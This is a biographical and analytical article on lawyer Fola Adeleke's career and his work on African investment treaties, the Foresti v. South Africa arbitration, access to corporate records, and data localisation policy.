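# Fola Adeleke: from international economic law at Wits to the Global Center on AI Governance

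## Legal training and early career in South Africa

Olufolahan (Fola) Adeleke is a lawyer who works on what governments and companies owe to the people their decisions affect. He is executive director of the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation that he and Rachel Adams founded in South Africa in 2024. He is also principal investigator of the African Observatory on Responsible AI, a research, policy and training programme, according to *Fola Adeleke*, a profile on the website of AI4D, a programme that supports AI research for development. His doctorate was in foreign investment law. A recurring problem in that field is how a state can regulate a powerful foreign company in the public interest after promising to protect it. Governments can face a similar problem when they try to regulate foreign technology companies. Adeleke also came to AI through a second specialism, the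 right to obtain records from the state and from companies, which led him to work on privacy and data protection.

Most accounts of Adeleke's early career are short biographies that he or an employer supplied. They differ on the field of his doctorate, his title at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg (Wits) and the order of his jobs. Records from the university and the South African Human Rights Commission resolve some of these differences.

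### Investment law and the Mandela Institute

International economic law covers trade, investment and finance between countries, including tariff disputes at the World Trade Organization. International investment law is the part that protects foreign investors and limits how the host state, the country they invest in, may treat them.

Much of this protection comes from treaties, such as bilateral investment treaties (BITs), in which two states promise to protect each other's investors. According to *The Role of International Human Rights Law in Re-Shaping Investor-State Arbitration* (2017), an article in the *International Journal of Legal Information*, states promise foreign investors fundamentally fair treatment, and many treaties let an investor and the host state choose private arbitrators, who decide whether the state broke that promise and can issue an award. This process, called investor–state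 dispute settlement (ISDS), lets a private company bring a claim against a government without asking its own government to take up the case, a power that is rare in international law.

If a government orders mining companies to transfer a share of ownership to citizens whom an earlier regime had shut out of the industry, a foreign company can argue that the order breaks an investment treaty. People who live beside the mine usually have no matching claim under the treaty if the company harms them, because the treaty protects investors but imposes few, if any, obligations on them.

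South Africa had a version of this problem while Adeleke was training. Its Constitution required the state to redress the inequalities of apartheid, but the investment treaties it signed with capital-exporting countries after 1994 did not reflect that duty. The government came to see the treaties as an obstacle to black economic empowerment, its policy of widening black ownership and participation in the economy. By 2014 it had decided to end them and replace them with a domestic statute, which alarmed foreign investors.

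Adeleke joined the Mandela Institute, a centre in the Wits School of Law. The school launched it in 2000 with Nelson Mandela's permission to use his name. The Institute's *About Us* argues that the economy still had to be transformed after the political change of 1994, and that the social and economic rights in the Constitution depend on a strong economy. It concludes that South Africa has to compete for investment that moves quickly and has few ties to any country. The Institute also acknowledges that growth enlarges the country's environmental, energy and mining footprint. A small full-time staff works with Wits academics and visiting experts on research, professional courses and public policy events.

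The Institute's subject has shifted over the years. An earlier notice, *Director of the Mandela Institute*, described a centre for research and training in global economic law that also ran the law school's continuing education programme. The World Trade Institute's *Building Trade Relations and Governance in Africa* (2013) reported that the Mandela Institute and the African International Economic Law Network hosted a two-day conference in March 2013 on how African economies could join the global economy in ways that benefit African people. Today the Mandela Institute lists six research themes, none with trade or investment in its name: digital governance, AI and data law; climate; water; minerals and energy; health; and corruption and accountability.

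### Cape Town, the appeal court and the right to information

Adeleke took both his first law degree (LLB) and his master's (LLM) at the University of Cape Town. Wits University's *Visiting and Honorary Staff* and *Fola Adeleke*, an entry in the member directory of the African Network of Constitutional Lawyers (ANCL), list both degrees without dates. The ANCL entry gives his nationality as Nigerian. In his author profile for The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers, Adeleke described his master's as being in commercial law.

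He also clerked at the Supreme Court of Appeal in Bloemfontein, which hears appeals from South Africa's High Court. The clerkship is known only from biographies, which leave its date unclear. It seems more likely to have come before his job at the Open Democracy Advice Centre, which he joined in April 2009, because Wits University mentions it just before that job and law graduates often clerk early in their careers. In his profile for The Conversation, Adeleke put the court directly before the Human Rights Commission, which would place the clerkship after the Advice Centre. But that two-line profile omits the Advice Centre, so he may have just skipped a job.

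The Open Democracy Advice Centre was a Cape Town organisation that worked on access to information. South Africa's Promotion of Access to Information Act gives people a right to records that the state holds, and to records that private bodies hold if they need them to protect a right. The second provision matters for a lawyer interested in corporations because residents who fear that a mine is polluting their water can, in principle, request records from the company as well as from the government department that licensed the mine.

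According to ANCL, Adeleke was the Advice Centre's research manager and coordinated research for its access to information and litigation units. *Fola Adeleke*, a conference biography from the Global Alliance for Justice Education (GAJE), gives his title as head of research. By then he was a doctoral candidate at Wits, already interested in disclosure by private companies, and most of his work for the Centre was on advancing the right to information elsewhere in Africa. At the conference, he presented freedom of information as a foundation for other fundamental rights.

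He then moved to the South African Human Rights Commission, the constitutional body that monitors human rights and, at that time, also promoted the use of the information law. According to Wits University, he was head of programme at the Commission's Right to Information Unit. Public records support the timing but do not confirm the exact title. The South African Government's *National Information Officers’ Forum hosted by the South African Human Rights Commission* (2013) is an invitation to a meeting in Pretoria on 4 October 2013 and lists Adeleke's Commission address for replies. The meeting covered how to use and enforce the information law, and which records public bodies should publish without being asked.

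In a speech from this period, published on the South African Government website, a deputy minister greeted "Programme Director, Mr Fola Adeleke" at a Commission event for information officers. The programme director at South African official functions is usually the person who chairs the proceedings, so the greeting is weak evidence that this was his job title. The "Mr" suggests that the event took place before he had his doctorate.

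### The doctorate and the titles at Wits

Adeleke dated his Wits PhD to 2014 in his profile for The Conversation. Wits University confirms the degree but gives neither a year nor a field. Four other biographies name the field in different ways: *Fola Adeleke* from the Atlantic Fellows for Social and Economic Equity, a fellowship programme at the London School of Economics; Routledge's note to his 2017 book, *International Investment Law and Policy in Africa*; one from MSI Integrity, a non-profit where he served as board secretary; and The Org's *Fola Adeleke*. The Org, a website that compiles staff profiles, is the weakest of these sources.

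| Source | Field of the doctorate | Position at Wits |
|---|---|---|
| Wits University | Not given | Visiting Senior Researcher |
| The Conversation | Investment law | Senior Researcher in Investment and Administrative Law |
| Publisher's note to Adeleke | International investment law | Visiting Senior Researcher |
| MSI Integrity | Not given | Senior Research Fellow |
| Atlantic Fellows for Social and Economic Equity | International economic law | Visiting Associate Professor |
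| The Org | International law | Senior Research Fellow; Visiting Associate Professor |

The four labels for Adeleke's doctorate differ mostly in breadth. Investment law is part of international economic law, which is part of international law, so all four can describe the same thesis. "International investment law" is the most informative, and it fits what he published afterwards.

None of these sources gives the thesis's title, research question or supervisor. The best clue to its contents is the publisher's note, according to which Adeleke adapted some sections of the book from the doctorate. The book covers investment treaties, human rights and the settlement of investment disputes in Africa, so the thesis must have dealt with some of these subjects. But it is unknown which sections he adapted, and he did more research in the United States before the book appeared, so the book's argument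 can't be assumed to be the thesis's.

Wits University says he joined the Mandela Institute as a senior researcher but lists him as a visiting senior researcher, so he apparently held the titles in that order. The entry covers his time at Harvard but omits the book and his later post as the Human Rights Commission's head of research, so it probably dates from around 2016 or 2017. The Institute's *Publications* list includes work by him for every year from 2015 to 2018. Most of it concerns mining companies' disclosures and the right to information, but it also includes a 2016 article on human rights and investment arbitration.

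Adeleke's title of "Visiting Associate Professor" came later. It appears in an Atlantic Fellows for Social and Economic Equity profile that also lists his current post at the Global Center on AI Governance, so the profile dates from 2024 or later. The Org says he has held the title since April 2014, which is hard to reconcile with Routledge describing him as a visiting senior researcher about three years after that. His connection with the law school may have begun in April 2014, and The Org may have listed his latest title with that start date.

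Either way, the title describes a visiting appointment, and shortening it to "associate professor" would wrongly suggest a regular academic post. The Mandela Institute page of Wits University's *Current Staff* did not list him in August 2026, as would be expected because the university lists visiting academics separately.

### Fellowships abroad and a second period at the Commission

In 2015 Adeleke attended the Mo Ibrahim Residential School on governance for development in Africa. He was also one of 25 young Africans in the first group of the Leading in Public Life fellowship, according to Atlantic Fellows for Social and Economic Equity, which does not give the year.

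Adeleke's two stays in the United States overlapped with or followed this period. He held a Fulbright scholarship, an award from the US government's international exchange programme, at a Columbia University centre in New York that studies sustainable investment. At Harvard Law School he was a clinical advocacy fellow, supervising projects on business and human rights in a clinic where students work on real cases and projects under a lawyer's guidance. MSI Integrity dates the Harvard fellowship to 2016 and places Columbia before it.

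Adeleke's biographies differ on whether his Fulbright scholarship covered Harvard as well as Columbia. According to Routledge's biographical note, he was a Fulbright scholar at both universities while he prepared the book. Wits University, MSI Integrity and the Atlantic programme link the scholarship only to Columbia and list Harvard as a separate fellowship. Their version is more specific and probably right, and the publisher probably combined the two stays to save space. However, all four sources are biographies, not records from Columbia, Harvard or the Fulbright programme.

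Adeleke may have worked for South Africa's Human Rights Commission twice, first in the Right to Information Unit and later as head of research. That would reconcile two accounts of his career. In his profile for The Conversation, he wrote that he had been at the Commission before he joined the Mandela Institute. Atlantic Fellows for Social and Economic Equity says he joined the Commission after Harvard, by which time he had already worked at Wits.

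Documents from the South African Human Rights Commission also place Adeleke there. The 2013 invitation dates from before his doctorate, and the Commission's manual for people requesting its records (2017) named "Dr. Fola Adeleke" as deputy information officer, one of the officials responsible for such requests. The manual does not give his main job. The title of head of research comes from the biographies, including his own profile for The Conversation, which also listed a current position at Wits. A visiting title at Wits would have allowed him to hold both positions.

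MSI Integrity placed his post as head of research before his arrival at Wits, which cannot be right if "arrival" means his first appointment there. It may have meant a return to the university as senior research fellow after he left the Commission. No source dates the end of his second period at the Commission.

As head of research, Adeleke led the monitoring of South Africa's compliance with its human rights obligations and the reporting on it to United Nations bodies, according to the Atlantic programme. Like investment arbitration, this work involves judging whether a state has kept its treaty promises, but here the promises are to the people living in the country.

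Adeleke was in the 2017–18 cohort of the Atlantic Fellows for Social and Economic Equity, a programme at the London School of Economics for people who work on inequality. He took the non-residential track, so the fellowship is not evidence that he moved to London or gave up his work in South Africa.

In a statement for the Atlantic Fellows for Social and Economic Equity, Adeleke argued that "the duty of corporations can no longer be a duty to avoid harm". He wanted companies to have a positive obligation to protect people, communities and the environment, and he named tax evasion and profit shifting, the practice of booking profits in countries with low taxes, as contributors to global inequality. Most of the investment treaties he had studied imposed no obligations on companies. In his book, published by Routledge in September 2017, he looked for ways to use such treaties to hold companies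 to account while still protecting investors' rights.

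## A human-rights approach to foreign investment in Africa

In a bilateral investment treaty, a host state usually promises investors fair treatment, compensation if it expropriates their property, and treatment no worse than it gives local companies or investors from other countries. These promises are worded broadly, so their effect depends heavily on the arbitrators who apply them. Adeleke wanted arbitrators to give more weight to human rights, and he wanted African governments to include duties for investors in their treaties.

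### How a claim works

Adeleke discussed an example of this process, Piero Foresti v. South Africa, in a policy paper two years before his book. In November 2006, members of two families from Carrara in Italy and a Luxembourg company requested arbitration at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body. They had interests in South African granite companies and relied on two of South Africa's treaties, one with Italy and one with Belgium and Luxembourg. According to ICSID's *Award* (2010), they argued that neither treaty required them to go to the South African courts first.

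Each side appointed one arbitrator, and the two sides agreed on a third to preside. The investors filed their written case in July 2008 and South Africa filed its defence in March 2009. A hearing in The Hague was to follow, and then an award.

The investors objected to two measures. A mining law in force since May 2004 replaced their old mineral rights with a right to apply for new ones, which they considered much weaker. The Mining Charter, a set of targets for the industry, required mining companies to be 26% owned by "historically disadvantaged South Africans" by 2014. The investors argued that the law had expropriated their mineral rights and that the charter would make them sell shares for less than they were worth. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, lists a figure of $375 million for the claim in its entry *Foresti v. South Africa*.

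South Africa replied that both measures served to undo the effects of apartheid and applied equally to local and foreign companies. It said the investors' companies still had the exclusive right to quarry granite, so they had kept the core of what they owned. It also argued that a general, non-discriminatory regulation is not expropriation unless the state has specifically promised not to adopt it.

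### Why critics say the treaties narrow a government's choices

The two sides were arguing about the line between expropriation and regulation, which international law has never drawn clearly. Adeleke (2015), in *Benchmarking South Africa's Foreign Direct Investment Policy*, described three ways in which a state can interfere with property. It can take the property outright. It can leave the investor with the legal title but remove every benefit of ownership, which lawyers call indirect expropriation. Or it can regulate for legitimate reasons and lower the property's value as a side effect. The state owes compensation for both kinds of expropriation but not for legitimate regulation, and it is often hard to tell indirect expropriation from regulation.

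Arbitrators have disagreed about whether a state's public purpose affects its duty to compensate investors. In Santa Elena v. Costa Rica, the tribunal held that the state's environmental purpose did not change its duty to pay for the property it had taken. In Methanex v. United States, the tribunal held that a regulation is not expropriation if it has a public purpose, does not discriminate and follows due process. Investment arbitration has no binding precedent, so a later tribunal can follow either approach. Adeleke placed black economic empowerment in this unsettled area of law.

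Critics say that the uncertainty affects governments even when nobody files a claim. *Public Interest and the Right of Investors*, an article on the website Afronomicslaw, uses the term "regulatory chill" for cases in which states hold back from regulating because investors could challenge them. A briefing by the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED, 2016) similarly suggested that large awards, legal costs and uncertainty might discourage governments that are short of money from regulating. Regulatory chill is hard to measure, though, because the evidence for it would be laws that governments never passed.

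### The argument of the book

Adeleke traced bilateral investment treaties back to the end of colonialism. Former colonial powers signed them with newly independent countries to protect their interests there, and African states later signed them with one another. Their number grew quickly in the 1990s, when signing one signalled that a country had liberalised its economy. By the end of May 2016 there were 2,946 worldwide. Adeleke cited research suggesting that African governments had often signed without understanding what a breach could cost them.

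His first premise is that this system favours the market over the state. He wrote that it "institutionalises neoliberalism", by which he meant the view that the state should have a smaller role in the economy. For example, some treaties ban performance requirements, such as rules that a foreign company must hire local workers or buy local products. He pointed out that today's rich countries used such policies to build their own economies.

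The second premise is that the state is responsible for the public interest. Unlike a company, which answers mainly to its owners, a government has duties to everyone in the country, including people who live beside a mine and have no share in its profits. If a treaty makes regulating the mine too expensive, the government can keep its promise to the investor only by neglecting those duties.

Adeleke used these premises to develop what he called a public interest regulation theory. Rachel Adams (2019), in *Further Analysis on Neoliberalism*, summarised it as a call for arbitrators and treaties to treat public interest issues, and fundamentally human rights, as paramount. Adeleke proposed seven factors for arbitrators to consider in disputes that affect the public interest. The book followed his article "Human Rights and Investment Arbitration", which Wits University lists in a 2016 issue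 of the South African Journal on Human Rights.

A list of factors can make an arbitrator's reasoning easier to check, but arbitrators would still have to decide how much each factor should count. Because tribunals do not have to follow one another's decisions, they could ignore the list unless states wrote it into their treaties.

The theory also has an internal tension. If human rights are paramount, an investor should lose whenever a regulation is needed to protect those rights. But Adeleke also wanted to protect investors' rights, and Adams described his aim as a "harmonisation" of investment law with human rights law. That sounds more like balancing the two, which would leave arbitrators with much of the discretion that worried Adeleke.

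### What the theory would have changed in Foresti

Under the treaties in Foresti, a lawful expropriation required a public purpose, due process, non-discrimination and compensation. South Africa could therefore have convinced the arbitrators that it was right to redress apartheid and still have owed the investors a large sum. Adeleke's theory would probably have helped the state more on the earlier question of whether the mining law was an expropriation at all.

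It is less clear what the theory implies for the amount of compensation. One answer is in the South African investment bill that Adeleke examined in 2015, which would have made market value only one factor, alongside how the investor had acquired the property, its current use and the purpose of the expropriation.

The arbitrators never ruled on any of this. In December 2008 the government had agreed to let the granite companies meet the 26% target instead by processing some of their stone in South Africa, which would count for 21 percentage points, and through an employee ownership scheme, which would supply the other five. In November 2009 the investors asked to end the case. The arbitrators dismissed the claims for good in August 2010 and ordered the investors to pay €400,000 towards South Africa's costs, about 7.5% of the €5.3 million the government had claimed.

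Each side said it had won. The investors argued that their claim had pushed the government into the deal. South Africa answered that they had received only what every other mining company was entitled to. In its statement after the award, *Government welcomes outcome of international case against South Africa (SA) mining law*, the government added that the Mining Charter already let companies offset part of the ownership target by processing minerals locally. The arbitrators declined to name a winner. Foresti is therefore weak evidence of regulatory chill, but it shows that a state can fend off every claim and still pay most of its own legal bill.

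The case also shows how little anyone except the investor and the state can take part in the process. Four non-governmental organisations led by the Centre for Applied Legal Studies, and later the International Commission of Jurists, asked to participate. The tribunal allowed them to make written submissions and told the parties to give them edited copies of the case papers, a step that Whitsitt (2009), in *An ICSID Tribunal Introduces Innovative Steps Into Non-Disputing Party Procedure*, called unprecedented. But it did not expect to let them attend or speak at the hearing. Seven weeks before the submissions were due, the investors asked to end the case.

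### Four alternatives to arbitration

Adeleke thought investor–state arbitration had failed African countries. It was increasingly expensive, offered investors little except damages, and dealt poorly with questions of public law. In an essay on the book, Regis Simo (2019) lists the book's four alternatives to arbitration and notes that Adeleke admits they are far from perfect. Adeleke judged them by whether they would attract investment, keep disputes out of politics, strengthen the rule of law and give investors a remedy.

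One alternative is to strengthen domestic courts and other parts of the legal system, so that foreign investors use the same institutions as everyone else. But investors want arbitration most in countries where they don't trust the courts. In his 2015 paper, Adeleke warned South Africa not to recreate the faults of international arbitration at home. He recommended clear criteria for appointing arbitrators, better ways to manage conflicts and more capable public institutions, all of which take time and money.

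Political risk insurance would compensate an investor for losses from events such as expropriation, which would reduce the need for a claim against the state. But it would not establish whether the government had acted lawfully, and an insurer that pays out may take over the investor's claim. It also would not help people the investor had harmed.

Under state-to-state settlement, which the World Trade Organization uses for trade disputes, the investor's home government would bring the case. That would filter out some weak claims. But Adeleke had called this option "impractical" when the Southern African Development Community (SADC) proposed it, because a government will not always agree with its investor about what caused the dispute. It could also turn a dispute over one mine into a conflict between two countries, which investor–state arbitration was supposed to prevent.

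The fourth alternative is to let regional human rights courts hear investment disputes. Their judges know human rights law better than most commercial arbitrators, but the courts depend on the governments they judge, which can suspend them. According to WilmerHale's *Investment Protection in Southern Africa*, SADC's tribunal had decided 21 cases when the region's leaders suspended it in 2010, after several judgments against Zimbabwe. Two years later they decided that a new tribunal should hear only disputes between states, which excluded investors and victims of human rights abuses.

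SADC has since dropped investor–state arbitration as well. Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr's *Investor-state dispute settlement in the SADC region* attributes the change to concerns about secrecy and cost. Qumba's *Balancing Investor Protection with a State's Regulatory Autonomy* gives 22 August 2017 as the date the amended rules took effect, about a month before Adeleke's book came out. The change fitted his 2015 advice that SADC should move closer to South Africa's position. It also made the quality of domestic courts more important.

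### Duties for investors

Changing where disputes are heard does not give companies new obligations. In *Book Symposium Introduction*, written for the Afronomicslaw symposium on the book that began in June 2019, Adeleke (2019) argued that treaties should contain obligations for investors and give states a way to enforce them, because some global firms have more capital than some emerging economies. He borrowed the economist Ha-Joon Chang's point that the global economy is a game between unequal players, and concluded that the rules should sometimes favour the smaller economies.

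His main example was the treaty that Morocco and Nigeria signed in late 2016, which obliges investors to uphold human rights in accordance with the laws of their home and host countries. Adeleke called it an "excellent attempt" to put into practice ideas that African regional bodies had already included in their model treaties. But because the clause relies on national law, it may add little where both countries have weak laws on, say, pollution or forced evictions.

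Adams's contribution to the symposium was mostly theoretical. She argued that under neoliberalism the law turns the state from the sovereign of a people into the regulator of a market. In her view, human rights can counter this because they start from the state's duty to its people, so governments should consider them when negotiating treaties, and arbitrators when deciding disputes. She added that the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights recognises the rights of communities as well as individuals. That is relevant to mining, where the harm often falls on a whole village.

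Simo looked at the Pan-African Investment Code. African Union members decided to develop the code in 2008, and its draft dates from December 2016. It protects only investments that foster sustainable development, and it leaves out the controversial promise of fair and equitable treatment. It also sets duties for investors on corporate governance, labour rights, bribery, natural resources and human rights.

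Experts had designed the code as a binding treaty that would replace existing bilateral ones, but political leaders made it a non-binding guide. Simo regretted this because it could prolong the patchwork of overlapping treaties that the code was meant to end. But he also noted that if the code had been binding, investors could have brought claims over losing their rights under the older treaties. Adeleke's proposals face the same problem, because writing better treaties doesn't end the old ones.

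The symposium was sympathetic to the book, and some of its contributors had ties to Adeleke. Adams later founded the Center with him, and Simo also worked at Wits. Koblavie (2024), later reviewing a book by Dominic Dagbanja in *Book Review*, credited Adeleke with recognising that investment law had neglected the public interest and the sovereignty of states. She called Dagbanja's position radical. Dagbanja argues that African governments have no constitutional power to sign treaties that conflict with their duties to their people, and that national courts should have the final say. Adeleke's position is more moderate, as he wanted to rewrite the treaties and use them.

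### Would stricter rules drive investors away?

An African government that needs jobs and capital may accept all this and still worry that investors will go elsewhere. Adeleke argued that if companies avoided countries that regulate foreign investment and refuse investor–state arbitration, China and Brazil would be falling behind. He also cited studies suggesting that companies care more about a country's market than about freedom from regulation.

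The comparison is of limited use for most African countries. China and Brazil have huge markets, so companies may accept rules there that they would reject in a small economy. China is also an odd example because it has signed many investment treaties that allow arbitration.

South Africa is a closer test, and critics of its policy had some evidence. The country ranked between 11th and 15th on the consultancy A.T. Kearney's index of investor confidence from 2012 to 2014, then dropped out of the top 25. A Kearney spokesman blamed a lack of "regulatory clarity", according to *Full Submission Promotion and Protection of Investment Bill of 2015* (2015), in which the Institute of Race Relations (IRR), a South African think tank, opposed the government's bill. The European Union's trade commissioner, Karel de Gucht, had called the decision to end the treaties "bad policy", according to tralac's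 *South Africa's Promotion and Protection of Investment Bill*.

This evidence has problems too. The index measures confidence, not investment, and many other things could have lowered it. South Africa rose from 15th to 13th between 2013 and 2014, when it was already ending treaties. Some old protections also remained. Engineering News' *Changes to investment Bill a 'self-inflicted' economic blow, think tank warns* pointed to survival clauses, which keep a treaty's protections in place for existing investments after a state ends it. So any effect on investment could take years to appear.

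The most serious challenge to Adeleke's claim may be his own earlier work. In 2015 he wrote that the bill's exclusion of indirect expropriation created "the most significant concern" about South Africa's ability to attract foreign investment. He also criticised the uncertainty created by conflicts between national and regional rules. His concern about uncertainty is compatible with what he wrote in 2019, because a strict rule can still be clear. His concern about expropriation is harder to reconcile, because it is about how much protection investors lose, however clearly the law is written.

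The evidence that treaties attract investment is also weak. IIED called it inconclusive, which is more cautious than Adeleke's description of the idea as a "false premise". A government that gives up arbitration may lose some investment, but keeping it may expose the government to claims without attracting any more investment.

### The continental investment protocol

African governments have since returned to the idea of common rules. Their heads of state adopted an investment protocol to the African Continental Free Trade Area agreement, as Afronomicslaw's *Public Interest Regulation Theory* noted. *AfCFTA Investment Protocol*, an essay on the protocol's environmental provisions, dates it to 2023. Koblavie called its human rights and environmental provisions extensive, but in August 2024 she still considered it an open question whether such provisions would lead to changes in national law.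 Unlike the Pan-African Investment Code, the protocol can bind states, but only those that ratify it and only once it is in force.

Investor–state arbitration remains common. Disputes involving states in sub-Saharan Africa made up 24% of the cases ICSID registered in 2025, the largest share of any region, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The challenges and opportunities of arbitrating in Africa* (2026).

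## From access to information to data protection

A treaty that obliges mining companies to respect human rights does little for people living near a mine if they can't see the company's records. Adeleke had worked on access to such records since his time at the Open Democracy Advice Centre, and he kept writing about it at Wits while working on investment law. He later turned to data protection law, in research for the Mandela Institute and in jobs in Canada.

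The right to information gives people access to records. Data protection limits what organisations may do with information about identifiable people, for example by stopping them from collecting more than they need or sharing it without good reason. Data localisation rules require organisations to store or process data inside a country, or restrict its transfer abroad.

Access to information, data protection and data localisation laws can all apply to the same mine. Residents could use the access law to ask for the company's tests of their water. Data protection law would normally stop the company from also handing over its workers' medical files. A localisation rule would determine whether the company could keep those files on a server in Ireland, but it would not prevent the company itself from misusing them, wherever they were stored.

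South Africa's Information Regulator now oversees both access to information and data protection. It enforces the data protection law, and in 2021 it took over the Human Rights Commission's duties under the access law.

### How residents can request a mining company's records

South Africa's access to information law covers companies as well as the state, while many countries' laws cover only the state. It does so because the constitutional right of access to information also applies to companies. The Promotion of Access to Information Act of 2000 sets out how to exercise that right.

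Suppose villagers near a platinum mine think it has contaminated their boreholes. They can ask a government department for the test results without giving a reason, but if they ask the company, they have to name the right they want to protect and explain why they need the record. They could cite the constitutional right to an environment that is not harmful to health, and say that the results would tell them whether the water is safe to drink. In Clutchco v. Davis (2005), the Supreme Court of Appeal held that a requester must reasonably require the record. Curiosity isn't enough, but the requester doesn't have to prove that no other source exists.

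The company normally has 30 days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. It may withhold trade secrets, some commercial information and other people's private details. But it can't use commercial confidentiality to hide test results that reveal a serious environmental risk. It must also release otherwise protected records if they would show a substantial breach of the law or an imminent and serious danger, and if the public interest clearly outweighs the harm of disclosure. If the company still refuses, the villagers can complain to the Information Regulator and later go to court.

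The Vaal Environmental Justice Alliance, a community group, won a case of this kind against the steelmaker ArcelorMittal South Africa. The group had asked for the company's environmental master plan, and the company objected that the group was trying to act as a second regulator. The Supreme Court of Appeal ordered disclosure in 2014, about three years after the first request, which is a long delay for people who need to know whether their water is safe to drink.

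The Act also covers only records that exist. A company that never tested the boreholes has nothing to release, and residents who don't know which reports a mine produces may struggle to describe the records they want.

### Information and power

In publications from these years, Adeleke treats access to information as a matter of power as well as procedure. The word "power" appears in three titles that Wits University lists: a 2015 chapter on "power contestations" over open government in Nigeria, the 2016 article "Pathologies of Power in Corporate Social Responsibility", and a 2017 article on the right to information and "the contestation of power" in South Africa's democracy.

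He wrote the 2016 article, a case study of the South African mining industry, with R. Ward and K. Stone. Corporate social responsibility usually means what a company does for society beyond its legal duties, but in South Africa a company must submit a social and labour plan to obtain a mining right. The plan sets out what the company will do for its workers and for nearby communities. Without access to the plan and the reports on it, residents can't easily check whether the company has built a clinic it promised.

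Another 2016 article, in the *South African Law Journal*, evaluated legal training built around community consultations, advocacy and access to information. Such training is useful here because a request to a company involves a legal argument about rights that many residents would struggle to write alone.

Adeleke also wrote a 2017 article with Rashri Baboolal-Frank on the conflict between the right to information and discovery, the procedure by which the parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's documents. Once a court case has begun, the Act generally doesn't apply to records requested for that case if discovery rules already cover them. Discovery is narrower because it is limited to documents relevant to the dispute. Villagers considering suing a mine therefore have a good reason to request its records before they sue.

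### The case against data localisation

In 2021 the Mandela Institute published nine policy briefs on data protection and localisation, most of them about Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa. Adeleke wrote the ninth, "Exploring policy trade-offs for data localisation in South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria". The Institute's publications list gives the author as "Adeleke. D.", but the title page names Fola Adeleke.

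Adeleke (2022) restated the argument in *Symposium on the Economic Impacts of Data Localisation in Africa*, his introduction for Afronomicslaw to essays from the same project. He began with two uses of personal data. In January 2021 Nigeria launched a register for Covid-19 cash transfers, which used satellite images and machine learning to find poor urban areas. In Kenya, lending apps were searching people's phones to judge whether they would repay a loan, and Adeleke blamed such lenders for pushing borrowers further into debt. He pointed out that neither use required keeping the data in the country.

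The Kenyan example supports his case particularly well because the harm came from what the lenders did with the data, and moving it to a server in Nairobi would not have stopped them. A Kenyan regulator might find a local server easier to inspect, though, and governments make that argument. Adeleke listed five common reasons for localisation: protecting personal data, giving the police access to it, national security, helping local companies compete, and making foreign companies follow the same rules as local ones.

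Localisation is common well beyond Africa. More than 60 countries have some form of it, according to *Data Localization* (Medine, 2024), a Center for Global Development paper whose subtitle calls the practice a "tax" on the poor. Peltola, writing for the University of Oxford's Global Economic Governance Programme, found that African governments mostly cite data protection and economic development as reasons for it. Nigeria, for example, wants to reduce its trade deficit in information technology, and South Africa regards data as a strategic national resource.

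#### What data is worth

Adeleke thought that people who treated data as a national resource misunderstood how it creates value. A company can use a data set without preventing another from using it, which is not true of a tonne of platinum. One person's data is also linked to other people's, which makes ownership hard to determine. And once personal data is public, the person cannot regain control of it. He concluded that the value comes from controlling the infrastructure that processes data, and that state ownership, which South Africa was then proposing, was unsuitable for data.

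A supporter of localisation could draw the opposite conclusion from the same points. If the value lies in the infrastructure, a government has a reason to want data centres in its own country, and a localisation rule is one way to get them. Adeleke answered that forcing such investment is expensive and risky in countries with unreliable electricity and unpredictable regulation. His argument depends on present conditions and would weaken as the power supply improved.

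#### Three countries' rules

In 2021 all three countries allowed transfers of personal data on conditions, but each also had another rule or proposal that favoured local storage.

| Country | Transfers of personal data abroad | Push towards localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Allowed to countries with adequate protection, or on other grounds such as consent | Technology guidelines from 2013 told companies to host subscriber and consumer data in Nigeria |
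| Kenya | Allowed with proof of safeguards, or on other grounds such as performing a contract | A minister could require certain processing to take place on servers in Kenya |
| South Africa | Allowed if the recipient was bound by adequate rules, or on other grounds such as consent | A draft cloud policy of April 2021 proposed state ownership of data generated in the country |

Adeleke saw "worrying signs" of de facto localisation in all three. Musoni, in *The Importance of Data Localisation in Cybercrime Investigations*, distinguished this from strict localisation, which requires local storage and prohibits transfers, either for all data or for a sector such as health. De facto localisation can result from a law with no such rule if its conditions for transfers are so demanding that companies keep the data in the country. Musoni gave the European Union's data protection law as an example.

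This is a problem for Adeleke's own proposals. He wanted African states to ratify the Malabo Convention, the African Union's 2014 treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, which allows data transfers under certain conditions. Such conditions can produce the de facto localisation he was worried about. Whether they did would depend largely on how many countries a regulator recognised as safe and how much paperwork it required for transfers to the rest.

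#### Trade, investment and competition

Kholofelo Kugler's "The Impact of Data Localisation Laws on Trade in Africa", the brief before Adeleke's in the series, covered only trade. Adeleke weighed trade against investment, competition and the reasons governments give for localisation.

Researchers can at least try to measure the economic cost. Badran (2018), in *Economic impact of data localization in five selected African countries*, used a computable general equilibrium model, which simulates how a change in one part of an economy affects the rest. The study covered Egypt, Morocco, South Africa, Kenya and Mauritius, but not Nigeria, the most populous country in Adeleke's comparison. The results of such a model also depend on its assumptions about how much a rule raises companies' costs. Even with a perfect estimate, a government would still have to decide how much economic cost to accept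 for privacy or security.

On investment, Adeleke cited studies that found localisation raised the cost of doing business for foreign firms. He acknowledged that it was not always clear who would bear the extra cost, but expected small and medium-sized businesses to bear a disproportionate share. That seems plausible, because a bank can pay for local servers more easily than a start-up that rents cheap storage abroad. The burden would also differ between countries. Musoni counted 25 main data centres in South Africa, 11 in Nigeria and five in Kenya, so a Kenyan company forced to store data locally would probably have fewer suppliers.

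Adeleke also thought that large technology companies with huge data sets could dominate markets in ways that ordinary competition law struggles to control. He proposed making systems compatible so that they can exchange data, encouraging data-sharing agreements, and giving people a right to take their data to another provider. He wanted Africa's regional competition authorities to work towards common rules. These measures address dominance more directly than localisation does, since a dominant company can usually afford a local data centre. But sharing agreements need supervision, because two large firms could use one to shut out a third.

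#### A continental rule

Adeleke's main recommendation was a common African rule against localisation, set in the African Continental Free Trade Area's planned protocol on electronic commerce. The rule would allow only narrow exceptions, such as for sensitive personal data that needs protection for national security. It would therefore rule out localisation for economic development, one of the two main reasons African governments give for it.

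The proposal is also in tension with his book on investment, in which he criticised treaties that ban performance requirements, such as rules on buying local products. A rule that foreign companies must use local data centres looks very similar, yet he wanted a treaty to ban it. He could reply that African states would be writing this treaty for themselves, and that the cost of localisation falls partly on small African firms. But in the book he argued for leaving governments free to choose their own industrial policy, and a continental ban would take away some of that freedom.

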